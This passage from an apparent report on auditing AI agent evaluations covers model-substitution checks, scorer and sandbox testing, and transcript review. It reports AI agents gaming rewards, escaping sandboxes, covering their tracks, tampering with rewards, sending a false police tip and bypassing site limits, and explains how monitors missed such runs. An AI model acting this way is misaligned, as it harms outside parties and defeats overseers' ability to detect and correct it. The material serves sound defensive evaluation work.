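**Cryptographic commitments.** Before the runs, the provider can publish a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This commits the provider to one file without revealing it, but doesn't show that the server used that file. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a response came from the committed weights while keeping them secret, but such proofs are still far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that, for each token from a 13-billion-parameter model, takes 986 seconds to generate commitments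 and 803 seconds to produce a proof. At that rate, a 2,000-token response would take about 41 days.

It is much cheaper to replay a sample of the responses on a trusted copy of the model. An exact match is too much to expect, because small numerical differences between computers can change the output. In one study that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same input produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 attempts, even with random sampling switched off. Their own method, Token-DiFR, has the provider and the checker use the same random seed. The model gives each possible next token i a score ℓ(i), the seed determines a random number g(i), and the provider outputs the token with the highest value of

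z(i) = ℓ(i) + T·g(i)

where T sets the amount of randomness. The checker recomputes these values and measures how far the provider's token falls below the highest one. For an honest provider the shortfall is usually zero, since more than 98% of tokens match.

Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen altered sample a more suspicious score than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished a model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999. Smaller changes, such as a slight increase in sampling temperature, were harder to detect when the provider and checker used different chips.

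A reviewer without the weights can't run this test. The provider could let a trusted third party run it on the provider's premises, after confirming that the weights match the published hash.

**Attested hardware.** A provider can also run the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor. The hardware hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The reviewer compares the signed hashes with published ones without seeing the weights.

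Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the slowdown for an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip. Output fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15% with a single request. The slowdown may differ for a large model spread across many chips. The reviewer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and needs hashes for both the weights and the software that serves the model. The check is possible only if the provider agrees to offer it.

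A reviewer can compare outputs statistically without the provider's help, but the results are less certain. To measure error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap, which sends chosen prompts and matches the answers to known models, wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with the claimed model and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

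Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem if substitution is rare. If 50 out of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, LLMmap would flag about 48 of them along with 29 that served the right one, so more than a third of its flags would be false.

Subtle or deliberate substitutions are even harder to detect. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell the outputs of full-precision models from those of compressed versions did no better than guessing. When compressed versions supplied only 20% of the responses, model equality testing detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognise standard test prompts and send those to the genuine model.

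Detecting that a model has changed is easier than identifying the model. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change to the model will change which one it favors. In tests on open models, their method achieved an AUC of 0.9 with checks that, run hourly at GPT-4.1's prices, would cost $2.20 a year. They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which a provider's public changelog directly confirmed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a related test that can detect a single step of further training, but the test needs token probabilities, which many APIs don't return.

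In the repair example, the reviewer could take a baseline just before run 1 and repeat the test between batches. If the test detects no change, all 100 runs probably used one model, but the reviewer would have to rely on the provider's signed statement to identify it. This evidence is adequate for an ordinary comparison of coding agents. If a safety decision depends on the result, the evaluator should ask for a replay or attestation, because a determined provider can evade the statistical tests.

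### The burden of keeping records

Once the operators have set up logging, software can write most of the audit file, including hashes, version numbers and token counts, with little effort. People still have to write the specification, explain the deviations and read the finished file. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial to compare a report with its earlier plan.

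The linking table is a better guide to how much to keep than legal logging duties are, because operators can keep whatever records its decision rules need. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence. According to Zhao, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

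Full transcripts and network traffic may contain stolen passwords, strangers' personal information or the answers to a test. Zhao suggests limiting the second writer's record to the fields the decision rule uses. For the network constraint, those fields would be the time, the destination and whether the gateway forwarded the data. To catch web searches made through the provider, the operators would also need to record which tools each API request enabled.

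Operators can delete sensitive content without breaking a hash chain if the chain covers a hash of the content rather than the content itself. *aiAuthZ* erases old encrypted content this way and records the erasure in the chain. An auditor can still check that an action took place and whether the system allowed it, but can't read the details. Operators therefore have to keep the content long enough to investigate faults that are discovered late. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, so a six-month limit would have erased the transcript before anyone knew to look.

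## Testing the environment before the first run

Good records let an auditor establish what happened in a run, but it is better to find some faults, such as Irregular's open connection, before there is a run to record. An evaluator can check a testbed in five steps:

1. Inspect the configuration of the live machines.
2. Run negative tests, which deliberately attempt what the constraints forbid.
3. Confirm that every task can be solved.
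4. Give the scorer submissions of known quality and see what it awards them.
5. Repeat the affected tests after any change.

This order saves effort because the inspection shows reviewers where to aim the negative tests, and they can reuse a solution that proves a task solvable as the correct submission when they test the scorer.

### Inspection, negative tests and solvability

An inspector needs to know where the scorer handles anything that the agent controls. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack begins by locating the scoring functions, the task files and the agent's environment, and mapping where they meet. Fixed search rules can find some faults, such as a scorer that runs submitted text as code, but they often miss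 logic errors. In the repair example, the scorer handles the agent's work when it runs the hidden tests on the repaired program, so an inspector would look there first.

A negative test can pass for the wrong reason. If the tester misspells the forbidden address, the connection fails whatever the gateway does. It helps to pair each forbidden action with a permitted one that uses the same route. An audit of *FDE-Bench*, a benchmark of deployment tasks, found that the agent's sandbox could reach a package registry on the allowlist but not GitHub. Given both results, a tester can be fairly confident that the proxy blocked the connection to GitHub and that the network wasn't down.

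The benchmark's developers applied the same idea to attacks on the scorer. They wrote three attacks and also tried each on a deliberately weakened scorer, because an attack that can't fool even a weak scorer is not a useful test. None of the three solved any of the 135 tasks the developers tried them on. In the benchmark's standard release tests, a crashed test counts as an error, never as a pass.

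An earlier audit of the sandbox found a serious fault that let the agent's processes reach the control interface of the container system that did the grading. The developers replaced that configuration and now run live isolation probes against every release. They say the isolation is meant to stop accidental and opportunistic access, not a hostile model that attacks the operating system's kernel. An evaluator who wanted to test hacking ability in the same sandbox would need stronger isolation and harder tests.

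Whether a task can be solved matters for safety as well as measurement. An impossible task lowers every agent's score, and Anthropic warns that agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for another way after it had disabled its own target.

The usual check is to submit a reference solution, which must pass. *FDE-Bench* dropped three tasks from an earlier version under this rule and a similar one that excludes tasks whose checking program crashes. One task's reference solution had lost a setting that its server needed, and the checking program crashed on the other two. The developers repaired all three and put them back.

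A reference solution shows that someone who knows the scorer can solve the task, but not that the instructions are sufficient. The developers found 63 graded behaviours that the agent's instructions didn't mention. In 29 tasks, for instance, the instructions didn't say that the system had to stay healthy for a fixed period. The reference solutions had passed anyway. A revision closed 56 of the 63 gaps.

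One remedy is to build a second solution in a different way, which succeeded on 132 of the benchmark's 136 tasks, according to its records. A better one is to give some tasks to a person who has never seen the scorer. An engineer with no access to the grading material, working with Claude Sonnet 5, solved 23 of 25 tasks, including one that none of the seven tested models had solved alone.

### Constraint 2, worked through

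Under constraint 2 in the repair example, the agent cannot read the scorer or the reference answers. The inspector first lists every copy of the hidden tests and reference repairs. Copies may be on the scorer's machine, in the image the operators use to build each sandbox, in a project's version history, and on a public website. The tester then tries to open each copy from the agent's account. To show that the method works, the tester also opens a file that the agent is allowed to read.

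The task instructions need the same scrutiny. In early versions of *FDE-Bench*, the specification contained 58 of the 61 constants that the hidden checks tested for. The developers wrote a program that copied the specification into a submission without opening the application's source code, and it solved the pilot tasks. They discarded the pilot results, removed the constants, and made it a permanent requirement that the copying program fail every task. A check of file permissions would have missed this problem because the answers were in a file the agent was supposed to read.

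The tester then gives the scorer an empty submission, a fabricated one and a correct one. The correct submission must score higher than the other two. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran this test on their own published benchmark, *ComtradeBench*, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service and submits a cleaned set. They compared the released scorer with F1, which here measures how closely the submitted records match the true ones.

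| Submission | Released scorer | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, with a tidy description and log | 0.648 | 0 |
| Invented records, with a matching description | 0.987 | 0 |
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

The released scorer judged correctness by comparing the number of submitted rows with the number the agent reported submitting, without checking whether the records were true. When the researchers attached a contradictory description to the correct records, the score fell by 0.398. An agent does not need to read the reference answers to score well under such a scorer, so an evaluator could enforce constraint 2 perfectly and still publish a meaningless score.

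The benchmark's scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and assembled the submission itself, leaving the model with almost nothing to decide. On the published leaderboard, two leading models each scored 97.5 and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the scorer, the models they compared still tied. After they also handed the scaffold's decisions to the model, eight models ranged from 0.974 down to 0. A script with no model is therefore worth running through the whole testbed before the first run. If it scores as well as a strong model, the testbed isn't measuring the model.

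For the repair testbed, the empty submission is the original faulty program, and the fabricated one could be a harmless edit with a message claiming that all the tests pass. Both must fail. The reference repair must pass, and so must a correct repair that looks quite different from it.

Reviewers can submit solutions they know to be wrong or correct to check whether a scorer is too lenient or too strict. *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used set of real software faults from public projects, has had both problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Because of how OpenAI chose the problems, the rate for the rest of the set may be much lower.

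Wang and colleagues describe that audit as finding the opposite fault, tests that incorrect solutions could pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite other work that found the same fault. It showed that the tests miss important cases and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

Partial credit needs a baseline, which is the score for submitting the files unchanged. In *FDE-Bench*, unchanged files solved no task, but they scored an average of 0.418 out of 1 on tasks that start from a broken system, because much of the system already worked, and 0.004 on tasks that start from nothing. Anyone comparing average partial scores between the two groups would mistake part of that difference for skill.

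An empty submission can also succeed on tasks that an agent is supposed to refuse. *τ-bench* tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks include requests that break the airline's rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The scorer could distinguish a refusal from an empty response by requiring the agent to name the rule that prevents the change.

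### How often benchmarks fail these tests

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 popular benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first covers task validity: an agent can succeed only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second covers outcome validity: a passing score shows that the agent completed the task. The third covers how developers report their results. The checklist's items include clearing old files between tasks, isolating the agent from the answers, and providing an automatic solver to show that the tasks can be solved.

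Applying the checklist to ten benchmarks revealed flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. Weak text matching raised scores on *WebArena*, a benchmark of web navigation, by 5.2%. Incomplete tests on *KernelBench*, which asks for fast low-level code, overstated the rate of correct solutions by 31 percentage points. On *SWE-Lancer*, a benchmark of software work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

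A year later, Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks of coding, web, desktop and command-line work. It found 219 flaws and produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine. The researchers had first sorted earlier incidents into eight classes of flaw and used those classes to write a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. The table pairs each class with a check that would suit the repair testbed.

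| Class of flaw | Check before the first run |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | Does anything the agent changed remain during scoring, apart from the submitted repair? |
| The answers come with the test | Can the sandbox reach any copy, including public ones? |
| The scorer executes material from the agent | Does that material run somewhere with no access to the score? |
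| A submission can give instructions to a language-model judge | Does the verdict stay the same when a submission contains irrelevant instructions? |
| The scorer matches text too loosely | Do wrong answers fail even when they contain the expected words? |
| The scoring logic has gaps | Do empty and incomplete submissions fail? |
| The scorer trusts results that the agent can influence | Does the scorer produce every result itself? |
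| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | Do the tasks still work when the operators remove them? |

BenchJack shows that exploits are possible, but it doesn't show that models used them in published evaluations. Its exploits were limited to information and actions available to a model during a run, but the coding agent that designed them had read the scorer's code in advance. An ordinary model might never find the same exploits. Even so, looking for exploits before the first run is better than waiting for a model to find one.

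Many of the flaws can be fixed. On four benchmarks without fatal design faults, the researchers alternated between finding exploits and patching them. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and reached zero on *WebArena* and *OSWorld*, a desktop benchmark, within three rounds. Since BenchJack was also used to evaluate the repaired versions, a different attacker might still find exploits that it missed.

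An audit of *AutoLab*, a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks, shows where such faults tend to be. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined each task's instructions, environment, scorer and recorded run. They found that 24 tasks exposed a shortcut to a high score:

- 11 had a fault in the scoring process, such as using the same input for every timed trial.
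- 8 let the agent read something that should have been hidden.
- 4 had answers that were publicly known.
- 1 had data with a predictable structure.

The first two groups account for 19 of the 24 faults. A reviewer could have found many of these before any run by reading how the operators built the environment. In one task, the build process put the correct labels for the final test into the agent's working image.

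*AutoLab* reports in its abstract that two-thirds of its tasks showed "exposures and reward hacking", but its detailed results support that figure only for exposures. In several exposed tasks, the agent did the work honestly. In one, the agent could read a file containing the expected output of a database operation, but it wrote a genuine implementation without opening the file. The score for that run was sound, though the testbed violated a "could not" constraint.

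Shao and colleagues also looked at 130 runs from *SWE-bench Pro*, a harder set of software tasks. In one run, the container held both the finished repair and the hidden tests, and the agent read them. They found supported problems in 14 runs (10.8%), but they had chosen runs that looked suspicious, so this rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

It is useful to record whether a flaw is present separately from its effect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checks every benchmark for each of 15 kinds of failure and marks each of the 120 combinations as observed or not observed, whether or not the auditors could measure how much the failure changed the score.

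### Anthropic's environments and its rules for partners

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system reviewed them all, but a person had to decide each case it flagged. In February, the company had discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. Anthropic also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's private reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

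In April, the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that environments and rewards had to conform to an agreed specification, and the people responsible for each environment used the time to test and fix it. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could return to training.

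The freeze kept the collection unchanged during review, and the specification gave reviewers a standard to certify it against. But the 10% figure counts only the faults the company recognised. Its detection missed some faulty environments, and in other cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A sensible safeguard would be to have a second person check a random sample of the dismissals, which nobody otherwise has a reason to revisit.

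To see what faulty environments can do, the company trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew were exploitable. In simulated scenarios, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several public Claude models. The company ran the experiment itself, and because it used only faulty environments, the results don't show how much harm a small share of them would cause. They do suggest that a faulty training environment can cause much worse problems than a wrong score.

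After the break-ins in outside evaluations, Anthropic also wrote rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The sandbox should have no internet access by default and should connect only to the model's API, whose keys stay outside the sandbox. Partners must verify this configuration before every evaluation. If an exercise needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

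Before starting, partners should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally it sits inside a second sandbox. Partners should test at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and each gives the model another chance to escape.

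This test checks the assumption that failed at OpenAI, that the sandbox's software could contain the particular model running in it. The model may be better than a human tester at finding an unknown flaw. But the test relies on the model searching as well as it can and reporting what it finds. A model that found a weakness but didn't report it would produce the same clean result as one that found nothing, so the supervisors need their own record of traffic at the outer sandbox.

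The remaining rules require partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a faulty sandbox lets the model reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to treat a real website as part of the simulation.

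### Repeating the tests after a change

A certificate applies to one version of the testbed. After revising its instructions and correcting a shared check, *FDE-Bench* repeated the release tests on all 64 affected tasks. On every task, the reference solution and the second solution passed, while the do-nothing submission, the copying program, a generic program and the three attacks failed. *FDE-Bench* also reran all seven models on the 32 revised or restored tasks, at a cost of about $28.

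The environment can change without any decision by the operators. The benchmark fixes the version numbers of the software it downloads, but a supplier can alter what a version number refers to, so the developers rerun the reference solutions before each evaluation. Machine load can also affect results, as two of the release tests failed when memory was short and passed on an idle computer. Rerunning such a test until it passes isn't enough, because the agents may run under the same conditions.

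Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or scorer, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. A new model therefore counts as a change even if the testbed is identical. For the repair testbed, reviewers would repeat the negative tests and escape attempts for each new model. They could keep the solvability results as long as the tasks, environment and scorer were unchanged.

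### Testing the tests

A test can also be faulty, and its faults are harder to notice because people rely on it to find faults. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five ways in which their own audit failed and a guard against each. They had edited questions from five safety benchmarks to check whether the scores of two small language models changed only when they should. For example, a change of layout should not affect a score, while a change to the thing being tested usually should.

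| Failure | What happened | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The edit never reached the scorer | A program changed the answer labels, but the scorer built its prompts in another file. On two benchmarks, every prompt reached it unchanged | Compare the prompts that the scorer receives, and reject the test if 20% or more are unchanged |
| The program misread the answers | It could interpret only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark and marked the rest wrong | Require it to interpret at least 95% |
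| The scoring departed from the benchmark's method | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotyped sentence | Use the benchmark's reference scorer, and inspect its raw output after every repair |
| The error estimate separated matching questions | The program resampled original and edited questions independently, which distorted the uncertainty | Resample each question together with its edited versions |
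| The measure didn't suit the benchmark | An unchanged score could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark | State whether the edit is supposed to change the answer |

The first failure can also happen in a testbed. An engineer might try the forbidden connection from their own workstation instead of the sandbox, or compute the starting hash of the wrong folder. Both tests would pass every time. Li and colleagues had checked whether their edits took effect, but they checked the old prompt-building program, while the scorer was using a different one. In the old program, only 0.2% and 1.8% of the prompts on the two benchmarks were unchanged.

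The researchers introduced another failure while repairing that one. Their new scorer retrieved the model's 50 most likely next tokens and searched them for the two possible answers. For most questions on one benchmark, neither answer was among them, so the scorer used a default. Edits to the layout then appeared to have exactly no effect, which is also how a good result would look. The researchers noticed the problem only when they inspected the raw probabilities. For each fault repaired, they recommend adding a test that fails if the fault comes back.

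They also propose a log entry with eight fields for every fault that auditors find in their own work:

1. An identifier and the class of failure.
2. When and how they found it.
3. Which results it affected.
4. How it appeared in the reported numbers.
5. Whether it was there from the start or came from a repair.
6. The fix, with a test that fails on the old code.
7. The main result before and after the fix.
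8. Whether the fault is fixed, disclosed but unfixed, or out of scope.

The fourth and seventh fields are the most useful because, without them, a reader could not tell what the wrong number was or how much it changed. This log would fit easily into the audit file's record of changes and deviations.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark reached the status that Li and colleagues call "confirmatory". None could have, because that status required six checks and two of them were still proposals, so the result is not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks. The study is also a single case with small models, and it lists only the faults that the researchers happened to encounter. It is good evidence that such faults occur, but it doesn't show how common they are.

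### What a clean set of tests leaves open

A testbed can pass every known check and still have a flaw, because the checks are based on faults already found. *FDE-Bench* had an unusually thorough set of release tests, yet the instructions for one of its tasks omitted a stage of the grading procedure. The task's reference solution passed, and the omission was discovered only when Claude Opus 5 failed the task. The size of a known flaw is also weak evidence about the others. Text matching inflated *WebArena* scores by only about 5%, but BenchJack later found that the benchmark leaked its reference answers.

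An evaluator can estimate how much the tests miss by planting known faults, such as an open port or a readable answer file, and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 18 of 20, their detection rate for faults of that kind is about 90%. Li and colleagues point out that this method is limited because the person planting the faults has to think of them first.

Reviewers can also estimate how many faults remain by having two people check the testbed separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so it is reasonable to guess that that reviewer found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 20. Together the two have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same things, as they would if they used the same checklist or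 the same language model.

Neither method can show that no flaws remain, but this limitation is more serious for some constraints than others. No finite list of attacks can establish that software has no unknown weakness. But if the reference answers reach the scorer's machine only after the operators have deleted the sandbox, the tests only have to confirm that arrangement and check that no other copy is within reach. It therefore makes sense to remove routes where possible and save the most demanding tests for those that must stay open.

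The approval record should state the limits of the testing, because no test can show that "the sandbox is secure." An auditor can check a statement such as "On 3 March, testers tried these 14 routes from the agent's account on version 2.1, with this model, and none of them worked," and the next reviewer can use it to see which routes nobody has tried.

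## Reviewing the runs afterwards

After an experiment ends, an auditor can look for violations in what the agents did. The finding is often something like "we reviewed the transcripts and found no violations". The strength of that evidence depends on whether the auditor has every run, how many of the runs a person or program examined, and how often that person or program recognises a violation when looking at one.

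Suppose the auditor of the repair testbed receives 90 of its 100 transcripts, reads half of those, and recognises two-thirds of the violations in them. If one run broke a constraint, and its transcript is no more likely than the others to be missing, the auditor has a 30% chance of finding the violation (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.67).

A program can check every run's total against a constraint like the token limit and will almost never misjudge one, so the main worry is that some runs are missing from the records. Other constraints require somebody to understand the transcript, for instance to notice that an agent has attacked a computer outside the exercise. Reviewers can then also miss a violation because the run wasn't in their sample, or because they read the transcript and didn't recognize the violation.

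### Missing runs

The simplest way to check for missing runs is to compare the number of transcripts with a count from a second source. If the model provider's usage records show 104 sessions and the audit file contains 100 transcripts, the auditor asks what happened in the other four. Operators tend to leave out runs that crashed, timed out or started with the wrong settings, and something is more likely to have gone wrong in those runs than in the rest.

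A software setting can also unintentionally keep records from reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A flag meant only for internal use switched off both the safety filters' blocking on these platforms and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. The review queue for this traffic would have been empty even if someone had asked for something dangerous. Operators can test for this by sending a harmless imitation of a violation through the system and checking that it reaches the queue.

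Outside investigators depend on what the company gives them. METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in relied on only part of OpenAI's data, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had often tried to cover their tracks, so even the transcripts that auditors receive may be incomplete.

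### How many runs to examine

Suppose an audit file contains k violating runs. A reviewer examines a random share f of the file and recognises a violation with probability s, the detection rate. The chance of catching any particular violating run is s·f, so the chance of missing it is 1 − s·f. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all k is (1 − s·f)^k, and the chance of finding at least one is:

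1 − (1 − s·f)^k

This is approximate because the outcomes are slightly dependent when a reviewer never picks the same run twice, but the difference is negligible in a large file.

Anthropic's first search found six violating runs among 141,006. If a reviewer had read 1,000 of them at random and recognised every violation, f would have been 0.0071 and the chance of finding at least one about 4%. A 95% chance would have required about 55,000 transcripts. At half an hour each, that is roughly 15 years of work for one person. A lower detection rate makes the task harder still:

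| Detection rate | Chance of finding at least one in 1,000 random runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Chance after reading all 141,006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2% | 55,000 | 100% |
| 75% | 3.1% | 74,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 111,000 | 98% |
| 30% | 1.3% | Not achievable | 88% |

The last column is optimistic because four of the six runs attempted the same exercise and made the same mistake. A reviewer who misread one would probably have misread the other three. In the extreme case, where a reviewer with a 50% detection rate recognises either all the violations or none, reading the whole file gives a 50% chance of finding anything, not 98%.

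Finding one violation is also much easier than finding them all. If a reviewer read every transcript and had an independent 90% chance of catching each violation, the chance of finding all six would have been only 53%. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer who finds one to search for others like it.

If a review finds no violations, the auditor needs to know what violation rate this rules out. Suppose a share p of all runs violate the constraint. The chance that n random runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 violates a constraint, an auditor needs about 30,000 runs with no violations found, assuming the review catches every violation. If it catches only half of them, the auditor needs about 60,000.

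The repair testbed has only 100 runs. If a reviewer reads all of them correctly and finds no violation, the evaluator can say that none of the 100 broke the constraint. For future runs, the same evidence supports only the claim that fewer than about 3% will break it, and only if the model and testbed stay the same.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic started its first search on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It could work so fast because it was looking specifically for models that had reached the internet from evaluations that were supposed to be offline.

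Anthropic first had to identify which runs might have had internet access. The configuration records were unreliable for this because both companies had believed the environments were offline. Anthropic used an agentic search, in which AI agents look through the records, because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search found the 141,006 runs but missed another set that also had access, which included the January incident.

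Reading all 141,006 transcripts perfectly would not have uncovered that incident, because its transcript wasn't among them.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. They included all those from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous capabilities, along with transcripts from training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and subagents that a main agent had started. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

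The reliability of a clean result from a two-stage search depends on both stages. If the scan flags 95% of violating transcripts and the reviewer recognises the violation in 80% of those, the overall detection rate is 76%. The scan is the more worrying stage, because the reviewer never sees the transcripts it misses. If an agent starts a program that contacts an outside server without printing the address, the transcript might contain no sign of the connection. The scan would also miss violations that don't involve the internet, such as an agent reading the reference answers from a file in its sandbox.

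Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the method works. A search with a detection rate of 47% would find all four about 5% of the time. The search's designers also knew about these incidents beforehand, so they could have chosen signs that fitted them.

Anthropic could check the scan by reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that it left out. If a sample of 30,000 contained no violations, the rule of three would put the violation rate below one in 10,000, but that could still mean up to 47,000 violations. To get below one in a million, reviewers would need to read three million transcripts and find no violations. Random sampling can limit how high the violation rate might be in a collection this large, but it can't realistically show that there are no violations.

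The result also depends on the severity threshold. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of its own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. A summary that reported only break-outs would have omitted these nonconformities.

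On 9 October, Anthropic published the results of a wider review. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), the company had at first concentrated on evaluations that were meant to be offline. It then added tests that use real websites, its employees' own use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. The review found models that had:

- exploited a flaw in a university's website to run commands on its server;
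- submitted real forms, including applications to a government agency;
- obtained data that normally required a fee or an access token;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July. The police system marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. The department says Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable."

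Anthropic had published the result of its search of 481 million transcripts 19 days before that discovery. The tip doesn't contradict the result, which covered only incidents as severe as the break-ins, but a reader can't tell from the totals whether the search left out this transcript, failed to recognise the problem, or dismissed it as minor. Anthropic could have avoided this uncertainty by also publishing a count of lesser violations.

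The tip is also a difficult case for a reviewer working from written rules. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. A reviewer who compared the transcript with the instructions might have correctly concluded that the model had followed them. Reviewers therefore need separate criteria for finding harm, such as "the model sent false information to a real organisation".

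### How often reviewers recognise a violation

Medical researchers have planted errors in manuscripts to measure how often reviewers detect them. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, had accepted. The 221 reviewers who returned a report mentioned an average of two. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three papers. BMJ reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, and training produced only small improvements.

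These are detection rates of 25% and 29%. An auditor should do better, because journal reviewers judge a whole paper without a list of constraints to check. But the experiments are a good reason not to assume that an expert who has read a document has found its errors.

AI reviewers can read far more, but their detection rate can vary greatly between cases. Anthropic tested its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the first three break-ins. The monitor combines a reviewer based on Claude Opus 4.8 with a second filter.

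| Model that broke in | Result with the model's reasoning included | Result with the reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions flagged; the monitor would probably have missed the incident | About 50% of actions flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | The monitor would have caught the incident | No flags |

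Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor detected the attack. With the research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm, as the actions alone did not look suspicious enough. A reviewer could therefore check each transcript both with and without its reasoning, and follow up a flag from either version.

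A detection rate also needs a unit. The Mythos 5 run contained almost 1,900 actions, so flagging 1% of them would have produced about 19 flags. Whether that counts as detecting the run depends on how many flags it takes to alert a person. If one flag is enough, long runs will produce many false alarms.

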